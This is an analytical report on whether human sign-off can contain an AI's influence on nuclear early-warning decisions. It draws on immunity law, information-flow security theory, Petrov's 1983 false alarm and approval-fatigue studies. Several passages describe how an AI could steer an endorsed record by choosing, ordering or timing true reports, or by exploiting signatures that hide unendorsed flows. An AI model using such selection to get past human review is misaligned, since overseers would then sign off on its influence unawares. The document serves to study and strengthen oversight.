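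Misinformation has a small average effect after it is corrected. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020) and found a remaining correlation of only 0.05, barely distinguishable from zero. Corrections worked less well when the false information came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late. All three conditions could apply to an AI assessment if a command trusts it, hears it in several briefings, and learns of the error late.

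Courts face the same problem, because judges often tell jurors to disregard something they have heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006), by Nancy Steblay and colleagues, reviewed 48 studies with 8,474 participants. In the usual design, mock jurors hear about a trial, and some also hear inadmissible evidence and an instruction to ignore it. On average, the verdicts of those who heard the evidence still leaned in its direction, although compliance could improve when the judge explained the ruling. These trials were simulated, and an average over many jurors can't show which of them the evidence swayed.

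In more recent experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write about public controversies. Some had an AI assistant that suggested biased endings for their sentences. These participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, but most of them noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

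Labeling a text as AI-written may not weaken its influence either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the message was about equally persuasive in each group. Both experiments tested members of the public on political questions, so trained officers judging a missile warning might respond differently. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an integrity label on a document protects its reader.

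### A legal rule against human taint

In criminal cases, American judges have had to decide what to do when forbidden information has passed through people's minds. The Fifth Amendment protects a person from having to testify against himself, but the government can compel him to talk if it grants him use immunity, a promise not to use his words against him. The compelled testimony then resembles an untrusted input, and a later conviction resembles a trusted output that the testimony must not affect. This comparison is an inference, since the judges did not describe the problem in terms of information flow.

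The modern rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). Two people refused to answer a grand jury's questions despite a grant of immunity because they thought it protected them too narrowly. The Court upheld the grant because the law also barred derivative use, which is any use of evidence obtained through the testimony. For example, prosecutors may not use the testimony as a lead or focus an investigation on someone because of what he was forced to say. If they later charge him, he only has to show that he testified under immunity. They must then prove that all their evidence came from a legitimate source "wholly independent" of the testimony.

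Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented because he doubted that anyone could enforce the rule. He argued that only the prosecutors would know how they got their evidence, so a witness who suspected them of using a forbidden lead could hardly prove it. Even honest prosecutors might not know, since information could pass through hundreds of employees before it reached a trial. He favoured transactional immunity, which bars prosecution for the offences that the testimony concerns. Justice William Brennan had pointed out in an earlier case that under such immunity nobody has to trace where the evidence came from. A ban on AI advice to nuclear decision-makers would also make tracing unnecessary, but it would lose whatever good the advice could do.

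### Oliver North's witnesses

The rule's hardest test came from the Iran-Contra affair, in which members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, a former National Security Council staff member, testified to Congress under immunity for six days in July 1987, live on national television. Special prosecutor Lawrence Walsh later brought North to trial, and a jury convicted him on three counts in May 1989.

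Walsh had foreseen the problem. His staff shielded themselves from the testimony and told grand jury witnesses to answer only from personal knowledge, according to *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, a chapter of his final report. The judge, Gerhard Gesell, gave a similar instruction at the trial. He accepted that the broadcasts had probably refreshed many witnesses' memories, but saw no way to determine what they would otherwise have remembered. He concluded that refreshing their memories was not a forbidden use of North's testimony as long as they told the truth.

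The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed in *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990). The majority held that the government uses immunised testimony whenever its witnesses draw on it to refresh their memories, organise their thoughts or change their accounts. Whether the resulting evidence was true made no difference, because the rule in *Kastigar* concerns use. (Integrity labels do not depend on truth either.) The judges described a witness who has completely forgotten an event, listens to the defendant's compelled testimony from the gallery, and then describes the event in court. Even if prosecutors had known the witness's name long before, the content of his evidence would still have come from the defendant.

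Gesell had checked only that prosecutors had found each witness independently. The D.C. Circuit also wanted to know what had shaped the witnesses' answers, and the record gave reasons for concern. A senior Justice Department official watched North on television in his office and read transcripts because he led a team preparing the Attorney General to testify. The Attorney General then appeared before the grand jury seven times. A CIA lawyer recorded most of the testimony on video, annotated the transcripts, and advised colleagues who later gave evidence. A witness who had never watched North could therefore pick up what he said from a colleague, with nothing to show that it came from him.

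The testimony of Robert McFarlane, a former National Security Advisor, troubled the judges most. He testified to Congress before North did, then asked to appear again afterwards. The second time, he revised parts of his account in response to North's testimony and remembered things he had not recalled before. He was later a key prosecution witness at the trial, and nobody examined how much North's testimony had affected his evidence.

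The court also rejected the warnings as a safeguard. A witness told to leave out whatever he had learned from North would have to know the source of his knowledge for every answer. Reading the transcripts would not reveal his mistakes, because a fact he learned from North would look the same as one he remembered himself unless he named the source. The majority reached this view by legal reasoning, but research on source memory supports it.

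### What an earlier record can prove

The D.C. Circuit set aside all three convictions and ordered a hearing that would go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. For each witness, prosecutors had to show that neither he nor they had made any use of North's testimony. The standard of proof was only that this was more likely than not, but it applied to every item. The judges described two ways to meet it:

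- The witness had never encountered the testimony.
- His evidence contained nothing that prosecutors had not recorded before he encountered it.

Lawyers called the second method "canning". Before North testified, Walsh's staff had recorded what potential witnesses said and sealed the material with the court. If a witness later says at trial only what he said in the sealed statement, the broadcasts cannot have supplied the content. In noninterference terms, the sealed statement stands in for the missing second run, because it shows what he would have said without exposure to the broadcasts. But it covers only the questions that someone thought to ask in time, and a witness could repeat his old answers with more confidence after seeing the broadcasts. A command could apply the same principle by recording an officer's judgment before he sees an AI's assessment.

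When Walsh asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, the court slightly relaxed its requirements in its second *United States v. North* opinion. Prosecutors no longer had to rely on those two methods alone, but they now also had to address whether the testimony had motivated a witness to come forward. The court rejected Walsh's argument that the evidence must be independent because his own staff had avoided the testimony, since isolating the prosecutors did not undo the witnesses' exposure to it.

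Chief Judge Patricia Wald had dissented both times. She noted that North's lawyers had not identified any tainted evidence, and predicted that the new requirements would make it virtually impossible to try anyone who had testified to Congress under immunity. Her prediction held in North's case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it, and Walsh decided that meeting the requirements would be too difficult and burdensome. Gesell dismissed the case on 16 September 1991, according to *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal* (1993). No court had found that North was innocent, or that his testimony had changed any particular witness's evidence. The prosecution failed because the government had to prove the absence of influence and could not do so with reasonable effort.

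### When a witness says he cannot tell

John Poindexter, North's former superior, also gave immunised testimony. His trial judge, more careful than Gesell, compared what witnesses were due to say with their earlier statements and questioned those whose evidence went further. North, who was one of them, said he could no longer distinguish his own experience from what he had heard Poindexter tell Congress. For example, he had seen Poindexter destroy a piece of paper, but claimed to have learned only from the testimony that it was a presidential order authorising covert action.

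The trial judge thought North was lying to protect a colleague and let him testify. In *United States v. Poindexter*, the D.C. Circuit overturned all five convictions. Under its standard, quoted in *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, prosecutors had to rule out even an influence for which witnesses "cannot at this time consciously account". The judge's disbelief was not enough, because showing that North had lied about his memory did not prove that it was untainted. Chief Judge Abner Mikva objected that a witness could now avoid testifying through "a well timed case of amnesia".

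His objection applies to military inquiries too. After a false alarm, an officer might blame the AI to protect himself, or deny that it affected him to appear independent. In either case, an investigator would need evidence that did not depend on the officer's word.

In the later case *United States v. Allen* (2017), a government witness read testimony that British authorities had compelled from the defendants, and his own account then changed substantially. The Second Circuit held that his general denial of influence could not satisfy the prosecution's burden. The law firm Patterson Belknap wrote in a commentary that the most effective proof against influence is testimony that stays identical before and after exposure. A change shows only that influence is possible, since a witness can also remember more for unrelated reasons.

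Courts disagree about how much influence is too much. In a case that the D.C. Circuit discussed, a prosecutor had read three volumes of a man's testimony without knowing it was immunised. Another appeals court did not believe he had put it out of his mind, and held that prosecutors may make no use of such testimony, even in planning a trial. Other courts have tolerated a slight effect on a prosecutor's thinking. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether to allow such an effect, but it was strict about witnesses. It would excuse a forbidden use of testimony only if the use was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt, which in practice often means that the remaining evidence was clearly enough to convict. Courts can therefore resolve some overdetermined cases without deciding which item persuaded the jury.

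A warning centre could not adopt the whole rule. When a court excludes a witness because nobody can show that he is untainted, a guilty person may go free. If a command excluded every officer who had read an AI's assessment, it might have nobody left to judge a real attack. The rule is also meant to prevent compelled testimony from having any effect, whereas a state that buys advisory AI presumably wants its advice to have some.

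### How much can still be recovered

People can sometimes disregard information, and it is fairly well understood when they succeed. In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (1997), Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave mock jurors a wiretapped confession and told them to ignore it. Jurors who were told that the recording was barely audible convicted about as rarely as people who never knew of the confession, while those who were told that the police had obtained it illegally convicted more often. They apparently disregarded evidence they considered unreliable but kept using evidence they considered true. Officers may therefore find it easier to disregard an assessment when they are told exactly what was wrong with it than when they are told only that it was unauthorised.

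Professional training gives partial protection. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested sitting judges in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005). The judges ignored a confession that police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer, but had more trouble ignoring a confidential conversation between a lawyer and his client, or an offer made in settlement talks. People can therefore sometimes disregard what they have read, but someone who has failed to do so may sincerely believe that he succeeded.

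Written reasons are also partial evidence. An investigator has good grounds to think that an officer used the AI's assessment if his log cites a submarine movement that appeared only there, but learns much less if the log never mentions the AI. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), by Petter Johansson and colleagues, showed how easily people can supply reasons. Its 120 participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice while looking at the photograph. In some trials the experimenter had secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified a choice they had not made by citing features that only the wrong face had. Ericsson and Simon's argument suggests that notes made while a decision is forming should be more useful than an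 explanation written afterwards.

The strongest reply comes from repeated trials, because they don't depend on the officer's self-knowledge. Exercises that vary only the AI's rating reveal the officer's average response. They also give some information about single cases, and Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out how much in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000).

Over 100 quiet nights with a high rating, the invented watch officer convenes a conference on about 20. With a low rating on those same nights, he would have convened one on about one night, so at least 19 of the 20 conferences depended on the rating. When the sensors report a launch, he convenes a conference on 95 nights out of 100 with a high rating and would have done so on 70 with a low one, so at least 25 conferences depended on the rating. The number cannot exceed 30, because a low rating would have left only 30 nights without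 a conference.

| Sensor report | Conferences in 100 nights rated high | Conferences if the same nights were rated low | Conferences that depended on the high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20 | 1 | 19 to 20 |
| Launch | 95 | 70 | 25 to 30 |

If the officer convened a conference on a quiet night after a high rating, these figures would show an investigator at least a 95% probability that he would not have done so after a low one. If a launch had been reported, that probability would be between 26% and 32%. Nobody could tell whether a particular conference depended on the rating, but the investigator would learn far more from the figures than from the officer's own explanation.

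The method still has limits. It assumes that there is a fact about what the officer would have done on each night, and that he behaves in exercises as he would in a crisis. It can also leave the rating's influence almost completely undetermined. Suppose another officer convenes a conference on 20 in every 100 quiet nights, whether the AI's rating is high or low. He may be ignoring the AI, or he may trust it on some subjects and react against it on others, so that a high rating prompts 20 conferences and a low rating would have prompted 20 on different nights. His average response to the rating is zero in both cases, so anywhere from none to all 20 of his conferences could have depended on it.

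## Endorsement: what a human sign-off does and does not establish

Exercises can measure how strongly an AI's rating influences an officer on average, but an assessment that arrives at 3 a.m. needs an answer that night. So an officer reads it, judges it sound and endorses it by signing it, and everyone after him treats it as the command's own view.

### A change of label, not of value

Formally, an endorsement changes only a value's label. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, set out when a program may do this. For the statement

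y = endorse(x),

the secrecy label of x must carry over to y unchanged. The program-counter label pc, which records what helped to determine which line is running, must also be trusted, so that an attacker cannot decide whether the endorsement happens. Neither condition requires anyone to check x.

Suppose the watch officer receives a rating of *high* from the AI and validates it. Before he signs, any effect of the rating on the conference would violate noninterference. Once he signs, the rating enters the conference record as a trusted input, so the same effect is no longer a violation. The AI has as much influence as before, but tests of the later steps no longer detect it. A command could pass all of those tests by having an officer sign everything.

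### Four questions about a signature

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sorted proposed rules for releasing secrets by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They suggested that the same four questions could apply to endorsement. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an officer's signature, which is this report's inference.

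| Question | For a released secret | For a signed AI assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What | Which part of the secret comes out, or how much of it? | Does the signature cover the rating, the reasons, the cited reports or the whole page? |
| Who | Can an attacker influence the release? | Who put this assessment in front of the officer, and could the AI have influenced that? |
| Where | Which part of the system may release it? | Which post may sign, and can an assessment reach the conference without passing that post? |
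| When | After what event, or after how long? | Had the radar data arrived when he signed, and does the signature lapse when new data comes in? |

A limit on how much a person may release or endorse can be worthless if an attacker controls which content is chosen. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log at most four digits of a customer's credit card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can collect the whole number over several purchases. Similarly, a command might let an officer validate only one paragraph of AI text per hour. If the AI chooses the paragraph, it can place a complete argument in the trusted record by the end of a shift.

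The promise of a human in the loop mainly specifies where information must pass. Sabelfeld and Sands classify intransitive noninterference, the condition closest to that promise, under "where" because it fixes the path that information must take. They left out "why" because the reasons for a release depend on the application and come before anyone writes the program. That omission is sensible for programs, but only the reason for signing connects a signature on a missile warning to the truth.

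### How one signature can hide another flow

Sabelfeld and Sands also proposed four principles as sanity checks on any rule for exceptions. Restated for endorsement, they are:

- Semantic consistency: swapping a part of the process that contains no endorsement for an equivalent part must not change the verdict. Two offices that deliver the same papers in the same order must both pass or both fail.
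- Conservativity: a process without endorsements passes only if it satisfies noninterference.
- Monotonicity of release: adding an endorsement to a process that passes cannot make it fail.
- Non-occlusion: an endorsement must not hide some other untrusted flow.

Each endorsement is an exception to the information-flow policy, so adding one weakens what passing the check means. Because of monotonicity, a command that responds to a critical audit by adding signatures makes it easier for its process to pass the check, but does not necessarily make the process safer.

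Non-occlusion is the principle that a headquarters is most likely to break. Consider a naive rule, adapted from one that Sabelfeld and Sands discuss. A process passes if, for any two runs with the same trusted inputs, either the trusted results match or one of the runs contains an endorsement. This rule satisfies the other three principles. Now apply it to a program that prepares a display:

```
report = endorse(assessment)
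order  = ai_ranking
display(report, order)
```

The first line is a legitimate exception. The second line copies an untrusted ranking into a trusted display without anyone endorsing it. But every run contains an endorsement, so the program passes regardless of what the second line does. In the nuclear counterpart, an officer validates the text of an AI assessment, and the conference display shows it among thirty other reports in an order that the AI chose. An inspector who asks whether a human validated the AI's contribution finds the signature and doesn't check the order.

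More careful rules have failed in a similar way. One of them, delimited release, lets a program reveal any expression that it declassifies anywhere in its code. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that a declassification on a branch that never runs can then permit a leak on the branch that does. A command would repeat the mistake if it listed the AI's rating as "validated" because its officers validated the rating in every exercise, while live ratings went to the display unread.

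*Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security* (Mantel and Reinhard, 2007) shows that one of its rules satisfies the first three principles, but argues that a formal proof of non-occlusion is impossible. Such a proof would have to compare the rule with an independent definition of secure information flow, and the rule was itself meant to supply that definition. The inspector has the same difficulty, because he can follow up every hidden flow he thinks of but cannot certify that there are no others.

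### Robust declassification and qualified robustness

*Robust Declassification* (Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers, 2001) gives a formal condition for who controls a release. A system may release secrets, but an attacker must not be able to learn more by tampering with it than by watching it. Formally, if a passive attacker, who only watches, cannot distinguish two states of the system that differ only in their secrets, then an active attacker, who also tampers, must not be able to distinguish them either.

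Myers and colleagues wrote the condition for programs. Let c[a] be a trusted program whose gaps contain the attacker's code a. That code may use only data that is both public and untrusted, and it may not declassify anything. The program is robust if, for all memories M₁ and M₂ and all attacks a and a′,

c[a] looks the same from M₁ and M₂ ⟹ c[a′] looks the same from M₁ and M₂.

An observer compares the public values the program writes during each run. On the left of the arrow, both runs must finish and their values must match, while on the right the values must match only if both runs finish. A program that releases a secret whenever a switch is on therefore fails if the attacker controls the switch, because he learns something only when it is on. A program also fails if the attacker can move a different secret into the location it releases from.

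Some reasonable programs fail too. If a company sells information and lets each customer choose between two secret files, an untrusted choice determines what the program releases. Qualified robustness allows for this by having the program endorse the customer's choice before acting on it. The test then treats the endorsed value as if it could have been anything. Each of the two memories being compared therefore has a set of possible runs, and every finished run from one must have a matching run from the other. The customer may determine the endorsed value but not whether the program endorses it. Myers and colleagues' rule rejects a program that endorses a value only when an untrusted variable is true.

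Qualified robustness does not depend on which value is endorsed. This suits the company because it does not care which file a customer buys, but a command cares very much whether the rating it endorses is *low* or *high*.

### Endorsing what the supplier could not read

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, found a different danger, in which an untrusted party supplies information that it cannot read. Their main example is a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. Alice submits her bid under a label that prevents anyone from opening it unless she and Bob both agree. Bob's program adds 1 to the sealed bid and submits the result as his own. The auctioneer endorses both bids and opens them, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin without having seen Alice's bid. Earlier rules for robust declassification allowed this because the endorsement had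 made both bids trusted before the auctioneer opened them.

Two AI systems that rate the same event could make the same mistake, and an officer might treat their agreement as confirmation. If the second system can submit a copy of the first one's sealed rating, it can always agree with the first without assessing the event.

Cecchetti and colleagues' remedy is transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse only information that its supplier could have read. It mirrors robust declassification. Both are defined by comparing four runs of one program, one for each combination of two secret inputs and two untrusted inputs.

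| | Untrusted input w₁ | Untrusted input w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Secret v₁ | Run 11 | Run 12 |
| Secret v₂ | Run 21 | Run 22 |

Robust declassification requires that if two runs with different secrets and the same untrusted input agree on everything public, they also agree when both are given the same new untrusted input. Changing the untrusted input therefore cannot expose a difference between secrets that was hidden before. Transparent endorsement requires that if two runs with the same secret and different untrusted inputs agree on everything trusted, they also agree when both are given the same new secret. Changing the secret therefore cannot give the untrusted party influence that it lacked before. Both definitions exclude certain irrelevant inputs, such as those of an attacker who learns less than he could have because he submitted the same value twice.

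On their own, the two conditions have limited use. Cecchetti and colleagues could guarantee robust declassification only for programs that never endorse, and transparent endorsement only for programs that never declassify. Nonmalleable information flow covers programs that do both. It applies the two requirements to each step of the runs rather than only to whole runs:

- The requirement on public events applies at a step if, for each secret, the two untrusted inputs have produced the same trusted events up to then.
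- The requirement on trusted events applies at a step if, for each untrusted input, the two secrets have produced the same public events up to then.

Information that the program has already declassified or endorsed may therefore influence later exceptions, while information that is still secret or untrusted may not.

In the auction, the remedy is to label Alice's bid as hers alone and Bob's as his. The ordinary flow rules then forbid copying her bid into his. A command could likewise keep each AI's rating hidden from the other system until both ratings had arrived.

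*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) restates all these conditions so that they are easier to compare. A program satisfies a condition if, for every attacker, some weaker attacker could have produced the same behaviour. The conditions differ only in what the weaker attacker may do.

| Condition | May the weaker attacker read public data? | May it change untrusted data? |
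|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | Yes | No |
| Transparent endorsement | No | Yes, but only by supplying values of its own |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes | Yes, but only by supplying values of its own |

The new definitions depend only on what a program does, while the 2017 definition also counts the endorsements it performs. If the auctioneer ignored both bids and always announced the same result, the auction would still violate the 2017 definition but not the new ones, because Bob's trick would no longer affect anything. Under the new definitions, a careless signature is likewise harmless if nobody uses the signed document.

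The last row of the table also shows the limit of nonmalleable flow for a warning centre, which is that the weaker attacker may supply any value. An AI that rated every quiet night *high* would satisfy the condition, as long as it made up the ratings itself.

### When every item is true

Sabelfeld and Sands briefly suggested a condition they called robust endorsement, under which untrusted data should not influence the decision to endorse. Taken literally, this would forbid all validation, because an officer who signs sound assessments and rejects poor ones lets each assessment influence whether he signs it.

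A workable version can let the AI's assessment determine whether it passes the officer's check, but must prevent the AI from influencing which check he applies, what evidence he sees or when he sees it. This version is an inference from their suggestion and from the rule that pc must be trusted.

An AI that prepares briefings will often break this condition without making a false statement. Suppose six true reports are available. Three suggest preparations for war: an adversary's submarine has left port, a missile unit has dispersed, and a military radio network has gone quiet. The other three suggest an ordinary day: the adversary's annual exercise began yesterday, its leaders are attending a public ceremony, and the radars show nothing unusual. The AI selects three reports for the officer, who traces each to its source, finds it accurate and signs. He could honestly have signed any of the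 20 possible selections, or 120 if the order matters.

A program with two reports has the same flaw:

```
if pick == 1:  shown = report_1
else:          shown = report_2
signed = endorse(shown)
```

Both reports are trusted, but *pick* comes from the AI. Because *pick* determines which report goes into *shown*, this implicit flow makes *shown* untrusted, even though it can only contain a trusted report. The officer then compares *shown* with the original, but this check succeeds for either report, so *signed* is whichever one the AI picked.

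In general, let R be all the reports available, c the AI's choice of selection, order and timing, and E what enters the trusted record. A robust sign-off requires

Pr(E = e | R, c) = Pr(E = e | R, c′),

for every record e and every pair of choices c and c′. As in the earlier test of the watch officer, each side means the probability if someone set the choice to that value. Checking each item for truth cannot secure this equality, because the reports in R are true whatever the AI chooses. Ranking violates it if the officer has time to read only the first few items. Timing violates it if the AI holds back the radar report until the conference has ended.

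Human staff also select and rank reports. The condition allows selection by anyone the state has labelled trusted, or by a fixed rule, such as one that always puts the current radar status first. If a state lets an untrusted AI select the reports, the signature confirms that they are accurate but not that they are a fair sample.

### Certified procedures and checks against the source

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark and David Wilson, describes an older way for untrusted data to become trusted, drawn from business accounting. Under its rules, only certified procedures may change important data, and each user may run only certain procedures on certain data. A procedure that accepts outside input must, for every possible value, either turn it into valid data or reject it. It must also write enough to a permanent log to reconstruct what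 happened. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

A certified procedure could check an AI assessment to confirm that every cited report exists, that the times are consistent and that a reported missile track is physically possible. Unlike a tired officer, it would apply every check every time. But false information can pass these checks if it is plausible. The simulated attack that reached NORAD's displays in 1979 would probably have passed, because it was designed to resemble a real attack.

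An officer can also compare what the AI wrote with the radar log. This should expose an invented or misquoted report if he opens the log itself and not a copy supplied by the AI. It cannot show that the radar was working properly, and it reveals an omission only if he reads beyond the entries the AI cited.

### Two signatures on one summary

The American two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The rule guards against one person who is disloyal, unstable or mistaken about the procedure. It was not designed to establish whether a warning is true, and two officers can correctly follow a procedure while acting on the same false report.

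The value of a second signature on an assessment depends on whether the two officers make their mistakes separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI summary wrongly reports an attack. In 20% of such cases it leaves out the evidence that would expose the error, and each officer then signs with probability 0.9. In the other 80% the evidence is there, and each signs with probability 0.05. One officer signs a false warning with probability

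0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

If two officers read the same summary without consulting each other, the probability that both sign is

0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.164.

The second signature removes only a quarter of the false approvals. If the two officers' errors were fully independent, both would sign with probability 0.22², or about 0.048, and the second signature would remove almost four-fifths. Ten officers reading that summary would all sign about 7% of the time, which is still more often than two officers with independent errors. The officers are honest and never speak to each other, but their errors are correlated because the same omission misleads them all.

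Clark and Wilson's account of separation of duty avoids this problem. In their purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and approve the payment. The clerk at the loading dock sees whether the goods arrived, so his record does not depend on the order form. A warning centre could copy this by having the second officer work from the sensor feeds, without seeing the AI's summary or his colleague's conclusion. If he sees the first signature before he decides, he may defer to it.

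### Confirmation by independent sensors

The strongest evidence of a launch is confirmation by a different kind of sensor, which American planners call dual phenomenology. Whatever produces a false heat signal in a satellite is unlikely to also produce a radar echo at the right place and time.

The benefit depends on how rarely the two kinds of sensor share a cause of error. Suppose the satellites and the radars each give a false warning on one night in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one night in a million. If one satellite error in 50 comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty computer that handles both feeds, the figure rises to about one night in 50,000.

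An AI that merges the two feeds can become a shared cause of this kind, because an error in merging them can make them appear to agree. The officer would need a direct feed to detect the error, as in June 1980.

Radar confirmation takes time and covers only physical events. An AI might also estimate that an adversary intends to strike within a day, but no sensor measures intent. An officer can look for other evidence, but if several analysts rely on the same intercepted message, their agreement is not independent confirmation, just as two signatures on one summary are not.

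### Petrov's refusal

The best-known refusal to endorse a warning took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors, but he reported a malfunction instead.

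Petrov later explained his reasons to journalists. In *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (1999), David Hoffman of the Washington Post reported that Petrov did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Pavel Aksenov's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), for the BBC, adds that the system gave the alarm its highest level of reliability. A detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and Petrov found it suspicious that this one had passed them all so easily. A group of operators told him they had registered no missiles, but under the protocol he had to rely on the computer. According to Hoffman, sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds had caused the alarm.

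Most of the usual grounds for endorsement would have failed that night. The automatic procedure had approved the alarm, but its many checks appear to have used the same satellite data, so one misleading reflection could satisfy all of them. A second officer at the same console would have seen the same five reported launches. Only the ground radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack, and they could not yet have detected a missile so far away. Petrov relied on his expectations about how a war would begin and on his doubts about a new system, neither of which came from the satellites.

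Petrov was right that the alarm was false, but that does not show his method was reliable. He told the BBC that he had never been sure, and put the odds at 50-50. If the five missiles had been real, the same reasoning would have delayed a true warning. Besides declining to endorse the alarm, he reported a malfunction that he could not yet prove. Under a procedure that allowed the report "launch detected, not confirmed by radar," he could have passed on what he knew.

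It is also uncertain whether his signature would have led to war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to use nuclear weapons could not rest on a single system and required satellites, radars and other sources to agree. Russia had an interest in saying so, but such a requirement is plausible. Even so, a validated warning would have reached a nervous leadership less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner.

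Petrov believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on. If he was right, the safeguard was the man on shift that night, not the requirement for a human to validate the alarm. He also had details he could question, including the number of missiles. An AI assessment that reduced everything to a rating of *high* would have given him less reason to doubt it.

### How carefully people review requests from AI agents

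Petrov faced one extraordinary alarm, whereas people who supervise AI agents face a stream of routine requests to approve a command, a payment or a change to a file. The danger is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

The best figures on human sign-off come from programming. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93% of its permission requests, and gave approval fatigue as a reason for letting software handle some of these decisions. The figure does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Measuring care would require knowing how often users approve harmful requests.

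Experience seems to change how people supervise rather than simply making them careless. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That may suit programming, where people can undo most mistakes, but it suits a warning conference less well, since an alert that has already gone out may provoke a response.

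Reading a request carefully may not be enough if it leaves out important information, such as where its data came from. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes attackers who plant false data rather than instructions, for example in the details of a payment. A user who sees the right amount and a familiar name may approve the payment, and so endorse the account number, without knowing that the number came from a hostile web page.

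Professionals also override warnings that come too often. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of hospital prescribing systems and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to miss an important one.

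A reliable AI could make its errors harder for the officer to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Checking a written assessment is a different task, and trained officers may do better. But if the same effect holds there, an officer whose AI is wrong once in a hundred assessments will be more likely to miss a given error than one whose AI is wrong half the time.

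## Putting numbers on how much advice can change a decision

An assessment's effect on the officer deciding whether to sign it can range from slight to overwhelming. Noninterference is a pass-or-fail test, so an officer whose decision the AI changes on one night in a thousand fails it, as does an officer who always obeys the AI. Quantitative information flow, which researchers developed to measure leaks of secrets, gives an amount instead. The usual unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

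### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a decision D whose possible values have probabilities p, it is

H(D) = −Σ p log₂ p.

If an officer is equally likely to convene a conference or not, his decision has an entropy of 1 bit. If he convenes with probability 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, because anyone who guesses that he won't is nearly always right.

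Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an assessment A and a decision D, it is

I(A; D) = H(D) − H(D | A),

where H(D | A) is the average uncertainty about the decision that remains once someone knows the assessment. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated. It is 1 bit if the officer always obeys a rating that is equally often *low* and *high*. The formula gives the same number if A and D change places, so it measures how closely they are connected and not which one caused the other.

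Mutual information also depends on how often the AI sends each rating. Suppose the AI rates every quiet night *high*. Because the rating never varies, its mutual information with the decision is 0, even though the watch officer in the invented table now convenes on 20 quiet nights in 100 instead of 1. Channel capacity avoids this problem because it is the largest mutual information that any mixture of ratings could produce. It measures how much the AI's ratings could affect the decision, regardless of how often the AI has sent each one so far.

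### Contamination

Most of this theory concerns secrets. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, adapted it to untrusted information. Their first measure, contamination, is the amount that someone could learn about the untrusted inputs from the trusted inputs and outputs. With a trusted sensor report S, it is

C = I(A; D | S),

which is the mutual information between assessment and decision once the sensor report is known.

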